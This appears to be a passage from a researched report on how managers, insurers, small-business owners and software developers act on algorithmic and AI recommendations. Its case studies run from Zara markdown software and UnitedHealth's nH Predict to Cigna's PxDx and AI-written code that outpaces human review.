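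The evidence for exaggeration is also indirect. Garcia and colleagues had no access to the algorithm and inferred the factor of 1.2 from how managers responded. Managers who cautiously moved only part of the way from the old price could produce a similar pass-through even if none of the recommendations were exaggerated. Software that accidentally overreacted to its data could also explain the pattern. The case for delegation depends less on this point, because the estimated gains barely changed when the researchers dropped the assumption that the designer chose the exaggeration to its own advantage.

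They also left out how rivals would respond. If all the hotels in a resort let the same company set their prices, they would have the same problem that economists suspect exists among RealPage's landlords.

### Clearance sales at Zara

The fashion chain Zara had a similar problem with its end-of-season sales, except that its managers cut prices too readily rather than lacking interest in changing them. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied software that recommended weekly markdowns to the manager who set Zara's sale prices in each country.

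Before the software arrived, managers divided the remaining stock by current weekly sales to estimate when it would run out, and cut the price if that was after the end of the sale. They also cut prices to merge groups of products. Under Zara's rules, two groups that reached the same price had to stay together for the rest of the sale, so each merger left the manager with one fewer price to set.

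The software forecast demand and searched for the prices that would bring in the most revenue, which sometimes meant leaving clothes unsold. Suppose the shops in a country have 100 jumpers left. At €20 they would sell 80 for €1,600, and at €15 they would sell all 100 for €1,500. The old rule favours €15, but the shops earn €100 more by keeping the price at €20, even if they throw the last 20 away.

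In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised revenue from the sale by 5.8%. Zara gradually introduced it elsewhere and assumed that managers would follow it, since their bonuses depended on revenue. In the winter 2010 sale, managers accepted 61.0% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% in franchise countries, where using the software was optional.

| Managers' decisions, winter 2010 | Zara's own shops | Franchises |
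|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommended price | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Zara's managers often cut prices that the software recommended leaving alone. The median recommended markdown was zero, while the median markdown they chose was almost 20%. The managers had all learned to worry about leftover stock. If the software was right on average, as the pilot suggests, their overrides shared an error that came from an old habit rather than an algorithm.

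In countries where Zara runs its own shops, managers were 0.9 percentage points more likely to override a recommended price for each extra week the stock was expected to last, and their average departure from the recommendation was about 11% larger. Each extra group of products to price raised the chance of an override by 2.6 points, which fits managers trying to simplify their work by merging groups. Franchise managers overrode slightly less when they had more prices to set, perhaps because they were glad to leave the harder cases to the software.

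Zara then changed what managers saw on the screen. In summer 2011 it added a measure of revenue, which compared what the sale had brought in with the value of the stock at full price, but this had no clear effect. A year later it added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year, so a manager who saw a score of 45 could tell whether it was good. Acceptance in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to countries with Zara's own shops.

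Zara made each change everywhere at once, so Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca had no control group. Managers of Zara's own shops also saw the new screens, and had helped to design them. Acceptance rose most, by 15.3 points, among the franchise managers who had accepted the fewest recommendations, and fell by 4.7 points among the most compliant quarter. Some of this difference may be chance, because people with unusually high or low scores tend to move towards the average the next time. Revenue also improved over the period, but the study can't show how much of that came from higher acceptance. Even after both changes, managers on average accepted fewer than 70% of the recommendations.

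### Merchants who overrode a decision tool

Neither study had a comparison showing what would have happened if the same firm had ignored its managers. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) provides one, from a randomised test at a car parts retailer. The retailer's software flagged products for removal from shops where they were not worth stocking, and its merchants could keep them. For each of more than 4,000 products, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of the shops and the merchant in the others.

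*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites the experiment's override rate as 71.24%. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but they raised profits on products whose sales were still growing and lost money on mature and declining ones. New products have little sales history for software to learn from, but a merchant may know that a popular car is about to reach the age at which a certain part wears out. The retailer could have kept much of the benefit by letting merchants override the software only for new products.

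Overrides helped in a later experiment, described in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025). At a chain of spare parts shops, software predicted demand and then calculated how much stock to hold. Merchants could change the demand forecast but left the calculation to the software. Their changes raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation.

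The 24 merchants in this test intervened often, changing the forecasts for about 80% of established products, according to the study's web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues. The result was probably better because they corrected the prediction and let the software apply the rule. In the first experiment, merchants replaced the final decision, so someone who knew something useful about demand could still draw the wrong conclusion about what to stock. But the experiments also tested different products and decisions, so the comparison doesn't prove this explanation.

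Merchants who change a forecast add errors of their own, so the change helps only if it removes more error than it adds. If the software's error is ε and the merchant's change is η, the variance of the new error is var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η). The variance falls only if 2cov(ε, η) is negative and larger in magnitude than var(η), so merchants must tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. In the experiment, var(η) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so the merchants reduced the variance by 2 × 2,065 − 2,361, or about 1,770.

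The managers' average change was only 0.32 units, so they improved the forecasts almost entirely by reducing independent errors. They would have done little to correct a shared error if there had been one.

Not all of the merchants' changes raised profits. Changes to the tenth of products with the highest total profit margins produced about two-thirds of the net gain, and changes to the top fifth produced 97%. For most of the remaining products, the changes made no clear difference, and in two of the lower-margin tenths they reduced profits. The merchants would have lost almost no profit by leaving the other four-fifths of products to the software, and would have had more time for the top fifth.

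### Advice for people who follow only part of it

Firms usually design recommendations as if people will follow all of them. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that this can harm performance when decisions depend on each other. In their model, a person follows the software with a fixed probability at each step and otherwise does what they have always done. Even if the person rarely departs from the advice, the result can be worse than either following all of it or ignoring it.

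For instance, a hotel usually accepts a tour group that pays €1,000. The software recommends turning the group away and then cutting the room rate to attract individual guests, who would bring in €1,200. The manager turns the group away but, out of caution, refuses to cut the rate, and the hotel earns only €700. Each choice looks defensible by itself, but if the manager was never going to cut the rate, the software should have recommended taking the group.

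Grand-Clément and Pauphilet therefore argue that designers should estimate how often people will follow the advice and choose recommendations that work at that rate. The hotel software's exaggeration is one way to do this, but managers learn to discount what they see. A designer could also recommend simpler plans that still work if the manager follows only half of them.

### The Las Vegas hotels

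Larger hotels may accept far more of the advice. In Gibson v. Cendyn, guests of Las Vegas Strip hotels sued several hotel companies and Cendyn, which supplied the companies' pricing software. They alleged that the hotels accepted about 90% of the software's recommendations and that it had raised room prices. As with RealPage, the acceptance rate depends on how close a price had to be to the recommendation to count as accepted. As with the nine family-run hotels, it also depends on whether a day on which nobody looked at the recommendation counts as a refusal.

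The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for the hotels in August 2025. By then the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with each other. They argued instead that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn together restrained competition. The court disagreed because the licences neither required any hotel to charge the recommended price nor limited its freedom to compete for guests. The case also did not involve software that passed confidential information between competitors, which was central to the government's complaint against RealPage.

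The alleged 90% acceptance rate could not fill that gap. A hotel may accept nearly every recommendation because the prices earn it more money, whatever its competitors do. The court held that choosing the same software as a competitor is not in itself an unlawful restraint, even if the software helps each hotel charge more.

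## Health insurers whose reviewers worked from an algorithm's output

When a health insurer wrongly refuses to pay for care, the patient bears most of the cost and the insurer saves money, so it has less reason to look for the mistake than a hotel that loses money by following bad advice on prices. Journalists have documented two systems used by reviewers at American health insurers. UnitedHealth's nH Predict forecast how long patients would need care after leaving hospital, and Cigna's PxDx picked out claims for doctors to refuse in batches.

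### How nH Predict forecast a stay

Medicare is the federal health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over. More than half of its members have chosen Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer must cover at least what traditional Medicare covers and the government pays the insurer a fixed amount per person. Each extra day a member spends in a nursing home therefore costs the insurer money. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reports that in 2022 traditional Medicare paid about $14,650 for an average stay in a skilled nursing facility, which is a nursing home that also provides therapy. Thirty days of nursing visits at home cost about $1,907.

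A company called naviHealth manages this kind of care for insurers. UnitedHealth, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in May 2020 for $2.5 billion. In four investigations for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) described how naviHealth used nH Predict, drawing on internal documents and on current and former employees, most of them anonymous. The usual procedure was this:

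1. A case manager, often a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation, and answers questions such as whether the patient can eat with a spoon.
2. The software finds similar patients in a database of 6 million.
3. It produces a six-page report that estimates how much therapy the patient will need, how long they will stay and on what date they should leave.
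4. As that date approaches, the case manager either asks for more days or recommends that the insurer stop paying.
5. A doctor at naviHealth makes the decision, and the patient can appeal.

nH Predict estimated a 16.6-day stay for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, a naviHealth customer, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress or use the toilet without help. More than a year later, a federal judge ruled that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of treatment. The stay was in 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth.

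In Albright's terms, nH Predict made a prediction, and naviHealth told Ross and Herman that the tool was only a guide to the help a patient might need. The company said it based coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria. Former employees said that after the takeover, they had to meet the predicted date. If they are right, the prediction had become a recommendation to stop paying.

Using a forecast as a coverage limit reduces the care an insurer pays for, even if the forecasts are accurate on average. Suppose five similar patients need 10, 13, 16, 19 and 27 days of care, and the software correctly predicts an average of 17. If the insurer stops paying for everyone on day 17, the first three patients go home when they are ready, but the other two lose 2 and 10 days of care. The insurer pays for 73 days instead of 85 and saves 14%.

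The forecasts may also have been too short in general. Ziad Obermeyer, who researches bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that people often leave nursing homes because they can't afford to stay. naviHealth's database also includes other Medicare Advantage patients, and if insurers had cut some of their stays short, the software would have based its forecasts partly on those shortened stays. naviHealth has not disclosed enough about its data to show whether the forecasts were too short, and it has published no study of the tool's accuracy.

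### A target for staying close to the forecast

In 2022 naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the length nH Predict projected, and for 2023 it tightened the target to less than 1%. Ross and Herman found both figures in internal documents, so the targets are better established than employees' accounts of how managers enforced them.

naviHealth calculated the percentage on the total for a group of patients. If the forecasts for ten patients added up to 100 days, their actual stays could total no more than 101. A case manager could therefore let one patient stay five days longer if others left early. All five patients in the example above could have had the care they needed, because their stays add up to exactly what the software predicted.

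That works only if the forecasts are right on average. If every forecast were 10% too short, a case manager could meet the target only by sending some patients home before they were ready. Case managers could therefore correct independent errors in individual forecasts and still meet the target, but they would miss it if they corrected an error that all the forecasts shared.

Chance would also have affected whether case managers met the target. One case manager had 27 patients. If each forecast were 17 days and actual stays typically differed from it by 7 days in either direction, the patients' total days would typically differ from the forecast total by about 36. The 1% allowance comes to less than 5 days, so the case manager would miss the target nearly half the time even if the forecasts were unbiased.

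A naviHealth spokesperson said that the target used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and was not applied to individual patients. When it was missed, the spokesperson said, supervisors looked for the reasons. Former case managers described much more pressure. Amber Lynch said that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. She and the other former case managers interviewed for that investigation said that most of their requests for longer stays failed.

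Staff had raised concerns before the targets became this strict. In 2021, employees in at least two states complained that naviHealth's doctors were ending payment for patients who still needed antibiotics through a drip, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor replied that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later said the company had not known of these complaints and that it trained its doctors to read every document. The employees had found the problem by looking at single patients, so someone with the authority to change the decisions could have corrected these errors by reading each patient's file, without an aggregate review.

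### More refusals before admission

Insurers can also refuse to pay for a nursing home before the patient arrives. Under prior authorization, a doctor or hospital must ask for the insurer's approval in advance. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained figures on these requests from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, and its Democratic majority's staff reported them.

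| Share of requests refused | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, all three types of post-hospital facility | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing only | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana, skilled nursing only | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS, skilled nursing only | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare refused about 3,000 nursing home requests in 2019 and about 34,000 in 2022, while the number of requests grew by only a quarter. This rise is weak evidence against nH Predict, though people often cite it, because the figures cover admissions and nH Predict's best documented use was to forecast how long patients would stay once admitted.

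Accounts differ on whether naviHealth also used nH Predict for admissions. An internal presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator running the tool to find the best placement for a patient still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the tool decided admissions. One current and one former naviHealth employee told Ross and Herman that staff had used it to screen admission requests until the summer of 2023.

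The timing doesn't fit a simple explanation either. naviHealth took over this work for UnitedHealthcare during 2021, but UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for nursing homes had already tripled in 2020. Humana had been a naviHealth customer since 2017, and its rate was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019. CVS, which developed its own tools, refused the most requests every year.

UnitedHealthcare made other changes that could have raised the rate. In early 2021 it tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to human reviewers. According to minutes from an internal committee, refusals increased in the test because of evidence that earlier reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model a month later. If the minutes are right, some of the extra refusals corrected earlier mistakes.

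naviHealth also had written rules that barred its front-line staff from approving certain requests, including most of those from people who already lived in nursing homes. Staff had to pass these to a doctor, who nearly always refused them, according to employees. naviHealth disputed this, saying that the cases were complex and needed a doctor's judgment, but also said it didn't know its own refusal rates. It withdrew the restrictions in November 2023.

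UnitedHealthcare refused about one in 70 nursing home requests in 2019 and one in eight in 2022, an increase of 31,000 refusals. The change was hard to see from a single file. Medicare's criteria leave room for judgment about how much nursing a patient needs, and a reviewer could usually point to a cheaper alternative, such as visits at home. A second doctor might disagree with a refusal but could not tell from that case that refusals had risen so much.

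The change also barely showed in the published totals. UnitedHealthcare's overall refusal rate rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, because requests for post-hospital facilities are a small part of the total. If they made up 2% of all requests, for example, a rise of 14 percentage points in their refusal rate would add less than 0.3 points to the overall rate.

### Why appeals catch few errors

Patients who appeal an insurer's refusal to cover a nursing home place usually win. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises figures from the health department's inspector general. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of nursing home requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of those refusals, and 95% of the appeals succeeded.

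Out of 1,000 requests, then, insurers refused 120. Patients appealed about 22 of those refusals, and all but one of the appeals succeeded. Nobody checked the other 98. The share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 17%, if none of those 98 patients had a good case, to 95%, if their cases were as good as the ones that went to appeal. The appeals alone can't narrow this range, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, while some of the sickest patients may be unable to.

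A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong, either. If an insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the insurer's official quality rating, so insurers may prefer to give in earlier, as KFF points out. In a 2022 audit, the inspector general had doctors' requests from 2019 checked against Medicare's rules and concluded that 13% of the refused ones should have been approved. The audit covered many kinds of care, so its result isn't directly comparable with the 95%, but the gap shows that treating the success rate of appeals as an error rate can be very misleading.

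The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" is an example of this mistake. The figure comes from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth and refers only to refusals that patients challenged (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). The lawsuit also alleges that 0.2% of patients appealed. PBS News Hour reported the same percentage for 49 million refusals by health insurers in 2021, so it may not be specific to nH Predict. It is far below the 18% that the inspector general found for nursing home admissions.

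Patients already in a nursing home have a faster way to appeal when the insurer stops paying. Across Medicare Advantage, these appeals rose from about 96,000 in 2020 to more than 227,000 in 2022, though enrolment also grew. Ross and Herman report that naviHealth's supervisors tracked the number of appeals closely. In 2023 one supervisor showed case managers that appeals had added tens of thousands of days to stays within a few months, and supervisors told staff to ask patients why they had appealed. The case managers thought their supervisors were worried about the cost, though the appeals could also have been a sign that the forecasts were too short.

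Patients who won an appeal often gained only a few more days of coverage. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in July 2022, then lost a third after naviHealth issued another refusal within days. He went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis. One former case manager said a supervisor had told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that the review could start again. naviHealth said repeated refusals had several causes, including that an obstacle to going home had disappeared or that the company disagreed with the outside reviewer.

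Appeals become an even worse measure of errors if an insurer can predict them. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to end in an appeal, with the stated aim of making the correct decision earlier. But if the company took more care only with patients who were likely to appeal, appeals would fall while the errors affecting everyone else remained.

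### Cigna's batches of refusals

Cigna's PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, was a list of tests and treatments, each with the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. It made no forecast. When a claim for a listed test gave some other diagnosis, the software marked it for refusal and passed it to one of the company's doctors. ProPublica, which investigated the system with The Capitol Forum in 2023, reported that the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said.

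According to Cigna's internal documents, its doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reviews took about 100 hours in total, but would have taken 25,000 hours at five minutes per claim. One doctor signed 121,000 of the refusals, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PxDx, said it saved money by making claims cheap to refuse. An ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was often cheaper for Cigna to pay for a minor test than to question it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the system. It had been paying every claim for this test without review. Its staff estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or some $135 per refusal. Cigna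 added the test, although staff also warned that this would annoy customers.

So Cigna knew roughly what the refusals would add up to before its doctors signed any of them. Patients couldn't see that total, because each saw only one bill and one letter. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, got a letter refusing to pay for a $350 blood test that his own doctor had ordered for persistent bone pain. The test had found a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna rejected his first appeal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to find one. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

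Few patients persist for that long over $350. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, 300,000 refusals would lead to 15,000 appeals, and even if every appeal succeeded, 285,000 refusals would stand.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes, and it denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It added that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. It declined to answer further questions. Former Cigna doctors confirmed that the spreadsheet counted refusals.

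The documents are good evidence of how many claims the doctors refused and how quickly, but they don't show how many Cigna should have paid. Muney said the system only picked out claims Cigna was entitled to refuse, and some mismatches must have been coding mistakes or unnecessary tests. But any mistake in the list would have affected every claim it applied to, and a doctor who spent a second on each claim could not have noticed it.

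### Where the lawsuits stand

The main case against UnitedHealth began in November 2023 in a federal court in Minnesota. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs also want to sue on behalf of other patients.

The judge dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the breach-of-contract claims to continue (Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2025). UnitedHealth's plan documents said that clinicians would make coverage decisions. The families accuse the company of breaking that promise (Chipman and Graham, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, 2026). The court could therefore decide the case on how much say the clinicians really had,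 without ruling on whether nH Predict's forecasts were accurate.

In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records, granting at least part of the families' request in six of seven categories, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then gave the families until 14 September to present experts in support of a class action. UnitedHealth meanwhile asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. In August the families objected in the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the request came more than a year too late.

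Humana faces a similar lawsuit over its use of nH Predict, and Cigna is defending one in California over PxDx. All three cases were still under way in late September 2026, according to Potter.

### What the rules require of reviewers

Since January 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare has required Medicare Advantage insurers to judge each patient's needs by that patient's circumstances. The agency told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use software to predict the length of a stay but may not stop paying because of the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient. Insurers may apply their own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete.

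A judge had already ruled in 1987, in Fox v. Bowen, that nursing home patients had a right to an individual assessment of their need for therapy, and that blanket rules could not replace it.

The harder problem is a reviewer who reads the file but follows the forecast when in doubt. The Senate subcommittee criticised the agency for not explaining how insurers should prevent this, and recommended that insurers adopt rules to keep predictions from influencing reviewers. The agency had earlier declined to make insurers report which software they used in these decisions because it thought the extra work would outweigh the benefit.

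State rules matter more for PxDx than for algorithms used in Medicare Advantage, where federal law overrides most state regulation. When ProPublica reported on PxDx, California already required insurers to investigate claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a doctor who merely approved the software's output would struggle to meet the state's requirement to be objective and flexible. Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has also required a licensed doctor or other qualified professional to make any refusal on medical grounds. The act bars insurers from using software that relies solely on data about groups of patients.

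Doctors already signed Cigna's refusals, so requiring a signature would have changed little. The Medicare agency has begun a pilot to collect refusal rates for each type of care, and expects to require reporting from 2027. Regulators could then see a rise like UnitedHealthcare's even if the overall rate barely moved, though KFF doesn't expect the data to be available for several years.

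## Language models that advise small firms and write companies' code

Each program in the earlier sections makes one kind of recommendation, such as a rent or the length of a nursing home stay. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can suggest almost anything, from a new product for a shop to the next hundred lines of a computer program. Some of the best evidence on what happens when firms accept such suggestions comes from small businesses in Kenya and from software companies.

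### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small-business owners through Facebook adverts in 2023. The owners ran poultry farms, food stalls, clothes shops and internet cafés, and earned an average profit of 19,550 shillings (about $120) a month.

The researchers randomly gave 322 of the owners an assistant built on GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number to get more detail on one. The other 318 owners received links to standard business guides, which hardly anyone seems to have used. The researchers then surveyed both groups on revenue and profit for about two and a half months, according to Columbia Business School.

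About a fifth of the business questions concerned ideas for new ventures. Money and farming each made up about a sixth. One coffee seller asked how to politely refuse credit to customers who didn't pay.

On average, the assistant made no clear difference. Owners who had it reported a monthly profit of 25,987 shillings afterwards, compared with 25,699 for the others. But the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports opposite effects on two groups of owners. The assistant made those whose businesses had performed below the median before the experiment do nearly 10% worse, and it may have made those above the median do over 15% better.

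The loss is better established than the gain. After a correction for testing several results at once, the p-value is 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain, so the gain misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers had registered in advance their plan to split the results by earlier performance, which makes it less likely that they found the pattern by searching through subgroups.

### Bad advice or bad choices

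The two groups of owners used the assistant in much the same way but reported different changes to their businesses. The figures below come from Otis and colleagues' online appendix.

| | Weaker businesses | Stronger businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average messages sent | 18.7 | 15.5 |
| Average suggestions received | 22.3 | 26.7 |
| Owners without the assistant who mentioned discounts or advertising | 41% | 55% |
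| Change in that share with the assistant | +12 points | −5 points (could be chance) |
| Change in the share who mentioned the assistant | +2 points (could be chance) | +10 points |

In a 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues trained a model to predict from an owner's questions whether the business was weak or strong. It was right 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss, and did no better with the assistant's answers. The first draft of the study had attributed weaker owners' results to their asking about harder problems, but Otis and colleagues later dropped that explanation.

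They now think the difference comes from which suggestions the owners chose. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, their article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that weaker owners more often acted on generic advice to cut prices or advertise, while stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. One internet café began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

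One conversation shows how reasonable a costly suggestion can look. A milk seller had lost customers after passing on a supplier's price rise, and the assistant's ideas included a free litre for anyone who bought ten. Suppose the seller pays 50 shillings a litre and charges 60. Ten litres then bring a profit of 100 shillings, and the free litre takes away half of it. The offer pays only if it at least doubles the number of such sales. (The prices are invented.)

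There is less evidence for this explanation than for the split itself. Weaker owners with the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising about 53% of the time, almost exactly as often as stronger owners without it. So discounts and adverts can't be harmful in every business. They may have been wrong for the weaker owners' businesses, or those owners may have carried them out badly, and counting words can't distinguish between these possibilities. Similar advice may also not be equally good for every firm, because a suggestion that suits a busy shop may be useless to one with few customers.

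GPT-4 is also far less capable than current models, so the effects may differ in size with an assistant built today. Few owners in the experiment competed with each other. Otis and colleagues note that if every shop in a town used the same assistant, the shops' practices might become more alike and price competition might lower everyone's profits.

Unlike in the cases in earlier sections, each owner in the experiment acted on only a few of roughly two dozen suggestions. But the assistant's provider was advising hundreds of firms, and if it had looked only at average profits, it would have seen no sign of a problem.

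### A company that doubled its code changes

Programmers accept suggestions from language models on a much larger scale. In most software companies, a developer submits a finished change as a pull request, a proposal to add it to the shared code. A colleague normally reviews the proposal and can ask for corrections before someone merges it, which puts the change into effect.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written.

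The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. But AI may not explain the whole increase in output. Comparing each developer's output before and after they began using AI, and allowing for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues estimate a gain of about 1.5 times. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates, neither significant at the 5% level.

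Gains were similar for junior and senior engineers, which differs from the Kenyan result. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a larger study of 160,000 developers, in which the least experienced programmers used AI most but the productivity gains went to experienced ones.

At He and colleagues' company, the number of reviewers grew by half while the number of pull requests tripled. Automated reviews filled much of the gap, rising from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The study's percentages imply roughly the following numbers for every 100 pull requests before the order:

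| Human review | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewer approved without comment | 50 | 145 |
| No human review | 11 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold. The share that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and they merged AI-written pull requests as often as the rest. The table shows how much less people wrote about each change, which is only a rough guide to how much less they checked, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

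Review is also limited in many open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub got no review, and that AI agents wrote most of the reviews the rest received. *On Autopilot?* (2026) also found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review.

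Code review is better at organisations that develop AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 of them and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people probably account for most of it.

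### What reversions can reveal

He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, as each developer's reversions grew 1.4 times while all of their pull requests grew 1.8 times. If thinner review had let many more bad changes through, that share should have risen.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. A change that breaks the login page will annoy customers within minutes, and undoing it is often the fastest fix. Reversions therefore best reveal faults that appear quickly and that someone can trace to one change.

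Reverts reveal much less about other faults, because developers often repair a bad change with a new one instead of undoing it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, but those fixes could have repaired old mistakes or new ones. He and colleagues looked for signs of new mistakes by checking what developers did in the week after they submitted an AI-written change. The developers were more likely than usual to submit a bug fix, but also more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general.

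The study also counted reversions without comparing how often developers undid AI-written and human-written changes. An undiscovered security hole or a duplicate function gives developers no reason to undo a change.

Extra work of this kind can become large even if no single code change deserves to be reverted. Suppose a company has 500 developers who each merge 40 changes a month, and each change adds one minute to their colleagues' work every month afterward, perhaps because they must update the same rule in two places. A reviewer would hardly notice a minute. After a year, the 240,000 changes would require 4,000 extra hours a month, the full working time of about 25 developers, yet the reversion rate could have stayed flat. These numbers are invented, and in practice developers would rewrite some of the bad code.

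### Much more code and a few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved bundles of related changes) by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions that users can install) rose by only 30%.

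Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which code is useful only when combined with human work, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for that work. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where C is the amount of code and H is human effort, and both start at 1. A 180% increase in code, which brings C to 2.8, raises output by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26% if human effort stayed the same.

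A release may contain more than it used to, so the gap doesn't show that the rest of the code was wasted. But Demirer and colleagues found little sign that users benefited. New apps became more common in most of the four online marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet. We can't tell which from the data, which also exclude software that companies write for internal use.

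When human reviewers can't keep up, a firm can let finished code wait, which loses some of the speed gained from using a language model, or merge more of it with less review, as the company in He and colleagues' study did.

### Slow costs across a codebase

Duplication is the clearest example of a fault that reviewers can miss when they look at one change. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that AI agents write more redundant code than human developers do, including passages that do the same job as existing ones but look different. The new passage may work perfectly, so a reviewer has to know that the company already has one like it, perhaps in a file the change doesn't touch.

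Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the extra work that such shortcuts cause later. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) examined 302,600 AI-written commits in 6,299 GitHub projects, tracked whether the debt they introduced remained in the latest version, and concluded that AI assistants bring hidden maintenance costs. He et al. cite other studies that found more complex code and more frequent rewriting.

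The results are mixed. He and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment by Borg, Hewett and colleagues, which found no sign that code written with AI help was harder to maintain when other developers took it over.

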